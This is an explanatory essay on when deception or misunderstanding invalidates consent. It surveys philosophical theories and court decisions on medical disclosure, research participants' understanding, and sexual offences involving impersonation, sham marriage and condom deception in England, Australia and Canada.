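A person may care about one deal-breaker much more than another. *How Not to Think about the Ethics of Deceiving into Sex* (Manson, 2017) describes a woman who would rather not sleep with older men. An older man dyes his hair, and she finds him witty and attractive. If she had known his age, she would probably have refused, but she might easily have changed her mind about older men instead. By contrast, a devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion would never have accepted a suitor who lied about his faith if she had known the truth.

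Manson uses these cases to defend the *gradable voluntariness* theory, which holds that lies, like threats, make a decision less voluntary by degrees. Only a lie about a strong deal-breaker makes the decision involuntary enough to invalidate consent. The strength of a deal-breaker depends on how different things would have to be for the person to know the truth and still agree. Manson admits that the theory needs a threshold, but points out that theories of coercion need one too.

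Bromwich and Millum reply with the example of a woman who won't sleep with married men but wouldn't have minded in a slightly different life. If a man who had lied to her about being married pointed out the next morning that she could easily have been someone who didn't mind, she could fairly answer, "But you deceived me into sex in this world!" Threats come in degrees because we ask what a person could reasonably be expected to resist, and what she would have chosen in another life has no bearing on that. They seem to be right about control. A lie that tips a close decision controls it as fully as one that reverses a firm decision. The strength of a deal-breaker matters more when we use consent as evidence. The woman who agreed to sleep with the older man still showed that she liked him a lot, whereas the devout woman's agreement shows nothing about her willingness to sleep with someone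 of another faith.

Manson also argues that Dougherty confuses permitting a particular person with permitting a type of person. If a woman puts out old winter clothes with a sign offering them to the homeless, a well-off neighbour who takes them acts without her permission. But she might later leave a parcel of clothes labelled for Bob, an unkempt man she often sees wandering about at night, who is in fact a well-paid professor of logic. Bob can't work out why anyone would give him clothes, but the label is clear, so he takes them. Manson thinks Bob does her no wrong, because she gave permission to him, even though she did so on a false assumption about him. We can tell the two kinds of permission apart by asking whether anyone else could have acted on it. A patient who agrees to an operation usually permits any suitable surgeon to perform it, but a woman who sleeps with a man because she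 thinks he went to Harvard has not given other Harvard graduates permission to sleep with her.

The distinction explains why many innocent mistakes are harmless, but it is less convincing as a defence of liars, because a permission can be about Bob without being valid. If Bob had dressed in rags to get the parcel, few people would say he was entitled to the clothes, even though the label would still have had his name on it.

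Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, doubts that even deliberate lies about deal-breakers always matter. In one example, a landlord will let a flat only to tenants who promise to sing in the shower every morning, and a tenant lies about being willing to. In another, a tenant insists on a flat where no child has ever lived, and the landlord lies about that. Jubb sees no serious wrong in either lie, though it would be different if the landlord didn't own the flat or the tenant couldn't pay. Jubb argues that if valid consent requires agreement on every detail that matters to the consenter, something less than valid consent may often be enough for permission. If valid consent requires less agreement than that, it can still be valid when the consenter has been told some lies.

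Jubb sorts lies by the interests at stake. Tenants have an interest in privacy, which gives them some room to mislead a landlord about their showers. People seeking sexual partners have interests in esteem and intimacy, which complete honesty can threaten. Impersonation is still a serious wrong, and Jubb explains why using the scene in *The Three Musketeers* where D'Artagnan poses as Milady's lover. D'Artagnan corrupts a relationship between two other people, exploits its exclusivity and causes her to break a promise. None of this would explain what Brian did wrong if Alice were single, so it can't replace an explanation based on her consent. The appeal to interests also brings back Dougherty's worry about imposing other people's values. Letting someone else decide which of a person's reasons for refusing sex deserve protection is harder to accept than denying a landlord much control over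 what tenants do in the shower.

### Fair transactions

The leading duty-first theory comes from research ethics. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Miller and Wertheimer deny that valid consent must be the kind of authorisation Faden and Beauchamp describe, in which the person substantially understands what she is authorising. They object that this standard can keep people who lack substantial understanding out of a study, even when joining would suit their preferences and either benefit them or be unlikely to harm them. They also object that it is unfair to researchers, who can't tell in advance when they may rely on a volunteer's consent and could be held responsible for her understanding without reasonable limit.

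Miller and Wertheimer propose an alternative view, in which consent is a transaction between two parties and its validity depends on whether the terms are fair to both. On this view, the person seeking consent plausibly has to disclose relevant information and avoid coercion and certain kinds of deception, but comprehension is not a further requirement. In PRIMR's *From the Director*, the head of that research-ethics organisation calls their paper brilliant but is unsure whether to accept its view.

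A researcher running a vaccine trial explains clearly to a volunteer that half the participants will receive salt water, answers her questions and gives her time to think. She signs, still convinced that she will get the vaccine. On the perceived-world reading, she has approved an injection of vaccine and nothing else. On the fair-transaction model, the researcher may inject her with salt water, because he did what he owed her and can't be expected to know that she still believes this. If he had told her that everyone would get the vaccine, he would have no valid consent, even though her belief and her signature would be the same.

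*Advance research directives* (2021) describes a related proposal that also separates the validity of consent from how much the patient understands. The proposal treats consent as a declaration between people that also affects third parties. Once one person has permitted another to do something, a bystander has neither a duty nor a right to stop it. This gives another reason to judge consent by what the parties communicate to each other, since a bystander can't see what someone privately believes either.

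Fairness alone doesn't determine which lies invalidate consent. Dougherty notes that two people negotiating a car lease may both bluff, one by playing down her interest and the other by misleading her about the lowest acceptable price, but neither may pay with counterfeit money. The legal philosopher Joan McGregor has suggested looking at what people expect, since exaggeration is normal in courtship but impersonation comes as a shock. In the 2013 paper, Dougherty objects that victims of spousal impersonation would still not be consenting to it even if it became common enough to surprise no one. The duties of fairness might instead cover any deception that affects the decision. A fair-transaction theory would then condemn the same everyday lies as the Intentions Thesis, but it would still allow Candace to store the skis if she knew nothing about Stalin.

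A fair exchange that leaves someone badly mistaken about the act itself is a harder problem for the theory. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, describes a woman whose religion forbids anyone to break human skin intentionally. She agrees to a biopsy of a growth on her lungs, thinking the doctor will pass a tube down her throat. He explains the advantages and disadvantages without realising she has misunderstood the procedure, and then cuts her open. If his explanation met every duty he had, a strict duty-first account implies that she consented. Taylor thinks she would rightly deny this when she woke up.

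### Autonomy without true beliefs

Taylor nevertheless holds that the woman's decision was fully autonomous. The standard view in medical ethics is that doctors must inform patients because false beliefs reduce autonomy. Taylor agrees that doctors should inform patients but rejects this explanation.

In one of Taylor's examples, Seamus grew up in Scotland and learned about North American animals from Disney cartoons, so he believes that raccoons are a few inches long. When he first sees ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Whether he directed his own action depends on facts about him, not on the facts about raccoons that make his belief false. If raccoons were tiny, his reasoning and his call to the police would have been the same. Taylor concludes that the falsity of a belief can't by itself make a person less self-directed.

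Deception is different because the deceiver tries to control another person's decision. Taylor compares three doctors whose patients all take a drug for high blood pressure, wrongly believing that it has no sexual side effects. The first doctor lies so that the patient will take it. The second shares the patient's mistake. The third knows the truth but is too lazy to correct a faulty leaflet, and doesn't care whether the patient takes the drug. Only the first doctor compromises the patient's autonomy, because the other two don't try to control what the patient decides.

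Taylor adds that the standard view would make autonomy depend on success. Suppose someone agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom he prefers, is also available. Jack's availability would have been a deal-breaker, but it would be absurd to say the decision to date Jill was therefore not autonomous.

Taylor argues that consent requires more than autonomy does. A bride who unknowingly says the wrong words may autonomously try to marry but fail. The biopsy patient likewise autonomously tried to consent but failed, and so did Courtney, because the skis had a property she would not accept. Ignorance of a better alternative doesn't defeat consent, so the person dating Jill has consented to dating her. If a third person, Jenny, had lied to him about Jack to get him to date Jill, he would still have consented, but not autonomously. Taylor concludes that health policy should secure both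 consent and autonomy.

This means using an awareness-first test to decide whether someone consented to what happened, and a test close to Bromwich and Millum's to decide whether anyone took control of the decision. The difficulty is distinguishing a thing's properties from its alternatives. "This drug costs more than an identical one on the next shelf" and "these skis belonged to Stalin" both describe a relation between a thing and something else. Yet Taylor holds that not knowing about the cheaper drug leaves consent valid, while not knowing that Stalin owned the skis invalidates it.

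A more modest combination seems easier to defend. The consenter has to be right about roughly what the act is and who is doing it, unless, like Jiang, she doesn't care. Beyond that, her consent stands if the other person has met his duties towards her, which include not lying about anything he has reason to think would change her mind. On this view, the biopsy patient and Victoria did not consent, but Courtney did if Candace was innocent.

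### Would the person still approve once corrected?

A simpler test could replace all these distinctions: an approval stands if the person would still give it after learning the truth. Dougherty (2013) comes close to this, claiming that a deception leaves sexual consent unaffected if the person would still have chosen to go ahead with "the veil of ignorance lifted". The test correctly ignores most errors about umbrellas and syringes. But it is unclear how much of the truth the person must learn, since people can learn only part of it.

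Bromwich and Millum credit an anonymous referee with the problem case. Riya, who knows little about Owen, is willing to sleep with him. If she learned about his taste in television, she would refuse. If she also learned that he always stands up to bullies, she would be willing again. To use invented numbers, suppose Riya agrees whenever her opinion of Owen is above zero. Her opinion starts at 2, learning about his taste in television lowers it by 3, and learning that he stands up to bullies raises it by 4.

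| What Riya learns about Owen | Her overall opinion | Does she agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2 | Yes |
| His taste in television | −1 | No |
| That he stands up to bullies | 6 | Yes |
| Both facts | 3 | Yes |

If we tell Riya everything, her consent passes the test, but if we correct her only about television, it fails. With ten unknown facts there would be 1,024 possible combinations of knowledge and ignorance, and her answer could change from one to another. So the test needs a rule about which facts to include. Including every fact would require a judgement that nobody could make, while including only the disputed one makes the result depend on what else she doesn't know. A duty-first theorist can at least give a reason for choosing which belief to correct. If Owen lied about the television programme, the theorist would correct that belief because it is the one he had no right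 to create.

Even with such a rule, the test can count nonconsensual encounters as consensual. In Matey's *Sexual Consent and Lying About One's Self*, Jane is married to Ed and secretly attracted to his identical twin, Bill. Unaware of her attraction, Bill pretends to be Ed and seduces her. She would have agreed if she had known who he was, and the lie would not have put her off. Most people would still say that she did not consent to sex with Bill. Matey explains this much as Manson explains the dark room case, by saying that Jane meant to give permission only to Ed. Someone can be willing to permit something without permitting it, just as an owner can be willing to sell a house without having sold it.

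The test can also reject valid consent. Manson describes a woman who enjoys casual sex but has always planned a long courtship with "the one". She spends the night with a man she thinks is handsome and shallow, then discovers over later dates that he may well be the one. She would have waited if she had known, but he did not wrong her by accepting her invitation. Corrected approval is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for permission.

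It works better as a way of finding out what people value. Jane's answer would show that she wants Bill, even though she never permitted him anything, and Alice's whether a lookalike would have done as well as Redford. But a partial correction can mislead here too. Someone who told Riya only about the television programme would conclude that she didn't want Owen, but if they had also told her about the bullies, they would have learned that she did. Asking people to judge again with hindsight has the same weakness, because hindsight may reveal one missing fact but not another.

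## Court decisions and patient studies on medical consent

Judges often have to decide whether a patient would still have agreed to an operation if they had known the truth about it. Such corrected approval is a poor test of permission, but judges mostly use it to decide whether a doctor's silence caused an injury. They decide separately, and by a much lower standard, whether the patient consented at all.

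In Britain and most of the United States, a patient who knows in broad terms what the doctor is going to do has consented, so the doctor does not commit *battery*, which is touching someone without consent. If the doctor kept quiet about a serious risk, however, the patient may still win damages for *negligence*, which is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care.

### Consent in broad terms

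The English rule on battery comes from a 1980 High Court case. According to PolyU's *Chatterton v Gerson*, a teaching summary from a Hong Kong university, a doctor operated twice on a patient's painful hernia scar. Neither operation fully relieved the pain, and after the second she lost feeling in her right leg and foot. She argued that her consent was invalid because nobody had warned her about numbness. The judge held that she only needed to know the nature of the procedure "in broad terms", and she did. He made an exception for doctors who withhold information in bad faith, which he treated as fraud. Her negligence claim also failed, because she also had to prove that she would have refused the operation if properly informed.

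The Supreme Court of California's *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972) shows how broad the terms of a patient's consent can be. A surgeon operated on Ralph Cobbs for an ulcer after explaining the operation but none of its risks. Cobbs bled internally from an artery at his spleen, and the surgeon had to remove the spleen. Spleen injuries that require a further operation occur in about 5 per cent of such cases. Cobbs then developed another ulcer and had half his stomach removed, and later he bled again because a stitch had dissolved too early. The court said that the patient should sue for negligence, not battery, because the surgeon had performed exactly the operation Cobbs agreed to.

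For contrast, the court listed earlier cases of battery. One patient agreed to exploratory surgery, and the doctor removed a breast. Another agreed to a hernia operation, and the doctor also removed both ovaries. A man agreed to prostate surgery without knowing that it involved tying off his sperm ducts. His surgeon performed the operation he had named, but sterilisation was part of the procedure rather than a risk of it. The court's distinction therefore depends partly on probability, and it is not obvious how a judge should treat a complication that occurs in most cases.

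Battery law combines two readings of the patient's approval. As on the perceived-world reading, she permits only an operation of the basic nature she had in mind. Her permission covers the operation's other features whether or not she knew about them, much as it covers the Scottish syringe.

The California court admitted that the choice between battery and negligence was close, and it mentioned some practical considerations. A patient who sues for battery doesn't need experts to testify about what doctors normally disclose. The doctor may also have to pay punitive damages, and his malpractice insurance may not cover him.

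### Mistakes about professional standing

Courts have had more trouble with cases where patients understand the procedure but are wrong about the professional standing of the person performing it. Two English criminal appeals on this issue, decided two years apart, are hard to reconcile.

In *R v Richardson* (1998), a dentist had kept treating patients after her regulator suspended her. The prosecution argued that the patients had been mistaken about her identity because they thought she was allowed to practise. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions for assault. It held that deception removes consent in criminal law only if it concerns the nature of the act or the identity of the person performing it. The patients knew who she was, and the court held that a person's qualifications are not part of her identity.

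In *R v Tabassum* (2000), a man without medical qualifications told women that he was preparing a breast cancer database for doctors. Three women let him examine their breasts and later said they had agreed only because they thought he had medical qualifications or training. The Court of Appeal upheld his convictions for indecent assault. It reasoned that the women had consented to the nature of the touching but not to its quality, because they had agreed only to touching for a medical purpose.

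The judges in *Tabassum* distinguished the dentist's case because the prosecution there had argued only about identity. A better distinction might be that the dentist gave her patients real dental treatment, whereas the women in *Tabassum* did not get a medical examination. But both sets of patients made much the same mistake about whether the person touching them was properly qualified. Whether that mistake concerned the act depends on how fully we describe the act. In *Tabassum*, it was true that he examined the women's breasts, but the fuller description, that he gave them a medical examination, was false. This is O'Neill's problem of opacity again, and it also makes it hard to separate *fraud in the factum*, or deception about what the act is, from deception about the reasons for agreeing to it.

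### What doctors must disclose

A patient who understood the procedure but not its risks can normally sue only for negligence, and must first show that the doctor should have told her more. For a long time, many courts let the medical profession decide how much doctors had to tell patients. Under the English *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did.

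In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the United States federal appeals court for the District of Columbia rejected this approach for disclosure. Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk with severe back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended removing part of a vertebra but did not mention that about 1 per cent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches nine years later. Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad medicine because it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed.

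The court held that a doctor must disclose any *material* risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably consider the risk significant in deciding about the treatment. Expert witnesses can say how often paralysis occurs, but a jury can judge for itself whether a patient would want to know. The court ordered a new trial, but Spence ultimately won, according to Valley News.

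The court said that materiality does not make the patient's understanding decisive. A doctor who makes a reasonable effort to explain has met the duty, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, doesn't fully understand the explanation. In the philosophers' terms, this is a duty-first rule, and it fits the process reading.

In *Cobbs*, the California court adopted the materiality test and set a minimum for disclosure. When a complicated procedure carries a known risk of death or serious harm, the doctor must disclose that risk and explain the possible complications in ordinary language. The court did not want patients to receive a "mini-course in medical science", and noted that the theoretical risks of even taking blood include death. It set aside the jury's award of $23,800 because the jurors might have based it on a finding of careless surgery, for which there was too little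 evidence.

British law changed later, with the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. She had a 9 to 10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. McLellan thought that serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that if she mentioned the problem, women would ask for caesarean sections, which she believed were not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck for twelve minutes. Lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy, and the delivery also left him with a paralysed arm.

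The Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery, partly because she had expressed worry about the baby's size but had not asked about specific risks. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the patients who know least are the least able to ask the right question. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

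The court took the part of the rule about the particular patient from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, in which a woman blind in one eye lost the sight of the other. The rule gives the patient with a phobia of Scottish objects some protection if the doctor has reason to know about it. It also goes some way towards requiring that the patient understand. The judges said that a doctor does not meet this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature. But the duty is to take reasonable care, so a doctor can meet it with a careful explanation that the patient still misunderstands. The doctor also need not explain the risks to a patient who says she would rather not discuss them.

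*Montgomery* left some doubt about who decides which alternative treatments are reasonable. The question arose again after a patient, Mr McCulloch, died in 2012. Inner Temple Library's *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024) describes how his doctor had not discussed treating pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the family's appeal. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a barristers' note, explains that the *Bolam* test still determines which treatments count as reasonable. The doctor still can't mention only the treatment she prefers. If ten treatments are possible and she decides, with responsible medical support, that four are reasonable, she must tell the patient about those four but need not mention the other six.

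*(Un)Reasonable alternative treatment*, by the law firm CMS, describes the *McCulloch* decision as a retreat from *Montgomery*. That seems partly right. The 2015 *Montgomery* judgment did treat the choice of possible treatments as a matter of professional skill, but it denied that doctors alone should decide whether to discuss an alternative. After *McCulloch*, doctors can leave out an alternative they judge unreasonable, provided that other responsible doctors would agree. The patient then approves one of the remaining options and may never learn about those the doctors excluded.

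### Would the patient have refused?

To win damages, a patient must show both that the doctor should have given a warning and that the failure to warn led to the injury, a requirement called *causation*. If she would have gone ahead with the treatment even after a warning, the usual view is that the doctor's silence made no difference.

American courts disagreed about whose decision to consider. The judges in *Canterbury* considered what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if told of the risk. They feared that an injured patient can only guess what she would have done, and that bitterness will influence her guess. The California court adopted the same test in *Cobbs* and shared the concern about hindsight.

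But the court in *Canterbury* also said that patients are free to decide "for any reason that appeals" to them. Suppose an amateur singer would refuse throat surgery with a 1 per cent risk of hoarseness, while most prudent people would accept it. If her doctor doesn't warn her and she becomes hoarse, a jury may find that the failure to warn didn't cause her injury, unless it treats her love of singing as part of her position. Dougherty objected to sorting deal-breakers by other people's ideas of what is important, and the same objection applies to the prudent-person test. Although the test might be a sensible way to handle unreliable testimony, it is a poor way to find out what the singer approved.

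In *Montgomery*, the trial judge had decided that Montgomery would not have chosen a caesarean even if she had been warned. The Supreme Court found that he had considered how she would react to the very small risk of grave injury to the baby, when he should have considered how she would react to the 9 to 10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia. Her obstetrician, McLellan, had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for a caesarean if she had known about that risk, so the Supreme Court found for Montgomery.

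As with Riya's changing opinion of Owen, the result here depended on which fact we correct, but the judges had a principled way to choose. They corrected the belief that the doctor had a duty to correct, and they imagined a conversation in which the doctor did not press her own recommendation. This test comes closest to the perceived-world reading because it treats Montgomery's acceptance of a vaginal birth as acceptance of the birth she had in mind, then uses evidence about her to work out what she would have thought of the real one.

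In *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, departed from both approaches. Carole Chester had back pain but was reluctant to have surgery, and she asked the neurosurgeon Fari Afshar about the risks. By her account, which the trial judge accepted, he replied that he hadn't crippled anybody yet. Three days later he removed three discs from her spine. He operated carefully, but she suffered nerve damage that left her partly paralysed. Such damage occurs in about 1 to 2 per cent of these operations, and Afshar should have told her so.

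Chester said that she would have put off the operation and sought other opinions, not that she would never have had it. The judge could not tell what she would then have decided. A later operation would have carried the same risk, but she would have had a 98 or 99 per cent chance of coming through it unharmed.

Lord Hoffmann thought this last point proved nothing. He compared it to arguing that a gambler who lost at roulette would, if told the odds, have stayed away that night and played at another casino the following week. With a delay, the patient would have faced the risk at a different time, but it would have been no smaller. Lord Bingham, who also dissented, did not think a doctor should pay potentially very large damages when the patient couldn't show that his silence had left her physically worse off.

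The other three judges found for Chester, though they accepted that ordinary principles of causation did not support her. Lord Hope's main reason was that a strict test would let patients who would have refused at once win, but deny a remedy to those who most need a warning, the ones who honestly say they would have found the decision difficult. Lord Steyn called the result a "narrow and modest departure" from the usual rules. Khoury (2005), in *Chester v. Afshar*, notes that the court had recently relaxed causation in another case, but never before in one about medical liability.

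The majority's approach fits the process reading. Chester's approval did not make her bear the risk, because Afshar had obtained it without giving her the warning she was entitled to, even though she might have approved the same operation later. The dissenters were probably right about causation. The majority had a good reason to protect her choice, but full compensation for paralysis is an odd measure of the harm of losing a chance to think it over. Her consent was still valid enough that the operation was not a battery. The Court of Appeal had said in *Afshar v Chester* that failing to warn a patient of a risk does not undo her consent, so any liability is for negligence.

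### How much patients and volunteers understand

All these rules allow patients to consent despite misunderstanding a good deal, and studies suggest that many do. Falagas, Korbila and colleagues (2009), in *Informed consent*, reviewed research on what patients understand. Surgical patients had an adequate overall understanding of what doctors had told them in only 6 of the 21 studies that measured it, and adequately understood the risks in 5 of 14.

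Some patients misunderstand what their treatment can achieve. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 1,193 American patients who had chosen chemotherapy for cancers that had spread. Chemotherapy can prolong life and relieve symptoms in these patients but is very unlikely to cure them. Yet 69 per cent of those with lung cancer and 81 per cent of those with bowel cancer did not report understanding that a cure was not at all likely. Some may have been expressing hope rather than estimating their chances, and the survey does not show what their doctors had told them.

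Volunteers for medical research have more to understand, because researchers may assign treatments at random and give some people a placebo. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (2015), by Tam, Huy and colleagues, combined the results of 103 studies. The table gives some of the averages.

| What participants understood or could do | Share of participants |
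|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 76% |
| What a placebo was | 53% |
| Random assignment | 52% |
| Name at least one risk | 55% |

Volunteers who answer a question about a trial incorrectly may have understood the trial when they signed up and forgotten since. But forgetting is a less convincing explanation when they hold a definite false belief about what the researchers are doing.

In 1982, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues coined the term *therapeutic misconception* for a research volunteer's mistaken belief that the research is individual treatment. She may think, for example, that the doctors chose her drug because it suits her, when a computer chose it at random. In *False Hopes and Best Data* (1987), Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues reported that 55 of 80 volunteers for psychiatric studies had no understanding of how the researchers would assign them to treatments.

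For *Therapeutic Misconception in Clinical Research* (2004), Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso interviewed 225 participants in 44 trials of many kinds. They judged that 62 per cent had a therapeutic misconception, meaning at least one of two kinds of belief. About 31 per cent had false beliefs about how far the researchers would tailor treatment to them, and 51 per cent had unreasonable beliefs about how they would benefit, so roughly a fifth had both. The 51 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because an optimistic volunteer may still understand how a trial works. A false belief about tailoring is more clearly a mistake about the procedure.

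### If consent required full understanding

Suppose that consent were valid only if the person understood everything important about what she was agreeing to. By the averages Tam and colleagues found, a typical randomized trial would then have valid consent from at most about half its participants, and from fewer if they also had to understand placebos and risks. Researchers would be experimenting on the rest without permission. Most of the lung cancer patients in the chemotherapy survey would not have validly agreed to their treatment either, even if it was the best available and they would have wanted it anyway.

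Researchers could respond by testing volunteers and turning away those who failed. In a review of ways to improve research participants' understanding, Flory and Emanuel (2004) found that scores rose in all five trials that used repeated tests and feedback, though they warned that participants might have memorised the answers. Miller and Wertheimer object that excluding people who fail would deny some of them a trial that suits them. It would also make the results less informative about similar patients.

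For ordinary treatment, it is even less clear what a doctor should do. A patient who refuses chemotherapy may understand it no better than one who accepts. If misunderstanding invalidated both refusal and consent, the doctor would have no valid decision to follow. If it invalidated only consent, patients who misunderstood a treatment could refuse it but not receive it.

Courts avoid these results by requiring only a broad understanding of the act and making the doctor responsible for explaining the rest. The therapeutic misconception is a problem for this compromise, because a volunteer who thinks she is receiving individual care is arguably wrong about what kind of activity she has joined. The women in *Tabassum* also agreed to one kind of activity and got another. Tabassum misled them, however, whereas a researcher may have explained everything properly. A proper explanation would excuse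 a researcher who had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, but not one who heard a volunteer say that the doctors would pick the best drug for her and handed her the form anyway.

Volunteers who mistake research for treatment might still join a trial if they understood the difference. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Reducing therapeutic misconception* by asking 154 patients about hypothetical trials. Some patients received an ordinary explanation, while others also learned how research differs from treatment and why it involves features such as random assignment. The fuller explanation reduced the misconception, but 52 per cent of those who received it were willing to take part, compared with 56 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Comparing groups can't show which individuals would have changed their minds, and the patients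 were not deciding whether to join a real trial. Still, the results give some reason to think that many people who join a trial under the misconception do not join only because of it.

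## Court decisions on sexual offences and contracts

When a doctor hides a serious risk, the patient can win damages for negligence even though she consented to the operation. Criminal courts have less room for compromise when someone lies to obtain sex. The liar has usually committed no sexual offence if the other person's consent is valid, but may have committed rape if it isn't. Judges have therefore tried to let only a few kinds of mistake invalidate consent.

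Under the traditional rule, deception prevents consent only when it is about what the act is, as when a man tells a patient that intercourse is surgery. This is called *fraud in the factum*. Deception about the reasons for agreeing to the act, as when a man lies about his wealth, is called *fraud in the inducement* and does not prevent consent.

As in *Tabassum*, the result depends on how much detail the description of the act includes. If a woman agreed to "intercourse", a man's lie about being single concerned only her reasons for agreeing, but if she agreed to "intercourse with an unmarried man", it concerned the act itself. A court has to choose a description before it can apply the rule, and nothing in the rule determines which one.

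During the nineteenth century, English judges changed their minds about whether a woman consents to sex with a man posing as her husband, as the High Court of Australia's *Papadimitropoulos v The Queen* (1957) recounts. In 1822, twelve judges considered the case of a burglar who had planned to get into bed with a woman this way, and eight thought that intercourse obtained by the deception would not be rape. An Irish court refused to follow them in 1884, and Parliament declared it rape the following year. In *R v Clarence* (1888), Mr Justice Stephen wrote that "consent to connection with a husband is not consent to adultery". But most of the judges in that case held that a wife had consented to intercourse with her husband even though he had hidden his venereal disease from her.

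### A sham marriage

The Australian case concerned Dina Karnezi, a Greek woman who spoke no English. In June 1956 she went to a Melbourne registry office with John Papadimitropoulos, who had asked her to marry him. They signed a notice that they intended to marry, and by her account he told her in Greek that they were now married. They rented a room as husband and wife and had intercourse over the next few days before he left. He testified that her uncle had told her the wedding was still to come. The jury convicted him of rape, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

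Two of the three judges in the state appeal court upheld the conviction. In their view, the woman had consented to "a marital act" but received "an act of fornication". The dissenting judge replied that she had intended to have intercourse with this man.

The High Court of Australia agreed with the dissenter and quashed the conviction. It held that rape is penetration without consent to the penetration, and that a woman can give this consent if she perceives what is about to happen, who the man is and the character of what he is doing. The judges accepted that Karnezi may never have intended to consent to sex outside marriage, and called the man's conduct wicked and heartless. But no court had convicted a bigamist of rape for deceiving his second wife, and the judges did not want to widen the definition of a crime that had carried the death penalty.

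The judges also said that the woman's mistake matters more than the fraud that produced it. Fraud mainly helps to show that the man knew about the mistake. In the philosophers' terms, this is an awareness-first account with a very short list of things the woman must be aware of. The list is hard to defend as consistent. A man who impersonates a husband performs the same physical act as the husband would, but Stephen treated it as a different act because one is marital and the other adulterous. If marriage can change the nature of the act when the man is an impostor, it is not obvious why it can't do so when the wedding is a sham. Legislators can settle the matter by choosing which description of the act counts. In New South Wales, the Crimes Act now provides that a person does not consent if they take part because they mistakenly believe they are married to the other person.

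### Condoms in Canada

Under Canada's Criminal Code, a court first asks whether the complainant voluntarily agreed to "the sexual activity in question". If she did, it asks whether fraud invalidated her agreement. Since *R. v. Cuerrier* (1998), fraud has generally required both dishonesty and a significant risk of serious bodily harm. If condom use counts as part of the activity, the absence of a condom is enough to show that she did not agree. If it doesn't, prosecutors must also prove that the man's dishonesty exposed her to serious enough harm.

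In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Hutchinson* (2014), a woman insisted that her partner, Craig Hutchinson, use a condom because she did not want to become pregnant. He secretly poked holes in it, and she became pregnant. All seven judges upheld his conviction for sexual assault but disagreed about why. Four held that she had agreed to the sexual activity, which they defined as the specific physical act, its sexual nature and the identity of the partner. They concluded that fraud invalidated her consent, because exposing a woman to a higher risk of pregnancy when she has chosen not to become pregnant can be serious enough to count as fraud. The other three held that she had agreed to intercourse with an intact condom, which was not what took place. They reasoned that people have a right to decide how others touch them, including with what, so there was no need to measure the harm.

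The majority's main objection to the fuller description was that it has no clear stopping point. If an intact condom is part of the act, an unexpired one or a particular brand might be too. Under the minority's test, a court might convict a woman who lies about using a diaphragm but not one who lies about taking the pill. It might also convict someone who hides an HIV infection but has a low viral load and uses a condom, although the court had decided in 2012 not to treat such a person as a criminal. The minority tried to limit the test to the physical touching, leaving out its consequences and the partner's age, wealth, marital status and health.

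The Supreme Court of Canada considered the issue again eight years later in *R. v. Kirkpatrick* (2022). A woman testified that she had told Ross Kirkpatrick she would have sex only with a condom. He used one the first time. When they had sex again that night he did not, and she realised this only at the end. The trial judge dismissed the charge. He reasoned that she had agreed to intercourse, and that there was no evidence of fraud because Kirkpatrick had not tried to make her think he was wearing a condom.

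All nine judges of the Supreme Court thought there should be a new trial. Five of them held that sex with a condom and sex without one are different physical acts, because only sex without a condom involves direct skin-to-skin contact. If the woman's evidence was true, she had never agreed to the activity, and prosecutors did not have to prove deception or harm. These judges pointed out that the fraud test, which requires a serious risk of bodily harm, would not protect some people whose partners ignore their insistence on a condom.

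The majority said *Hutchinson* still governs cases of sabotaged condoms. If a woman discovers the sabotage during sex, she can withdraw her consent, but if she discovers it afterwards, prosecutors must prove fraud. The other four judges called this distinction incoherent. They thought *Hutchinson* had excluded every form of condom use from the sexual activity, and that the new trial should be about fraud.

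The majority had good reasons for protecting the woman in *Kirkpatrick*, but the four judges seem right about the distinction. Both women had made protection a condition of sex, and neither got it. Direct skin contact is a real physical difference between the cases, but it does not explain why only one woman's condition helped define what she agreed to. The Australian state of Victoria, where Papadimitropoulos stood trial, avoided the problem with legislation that took effect in 2023. Under that legislation, there is no consent if someone has sex on the basis that a condom will be used and the partner intentionally leaves it off, removes it or tampers with it.

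### Lies close to the act in England

The Sexual Offences Act 2003 defines consent as agreement by choice, given by someone who is free and able to choose. Under section 76, a court must conclude that there was no consent if the defendant intentionally deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act, or obtained consent by impersonating someone she knew personally. For other lies, judges have had to decide how the general definition applies.

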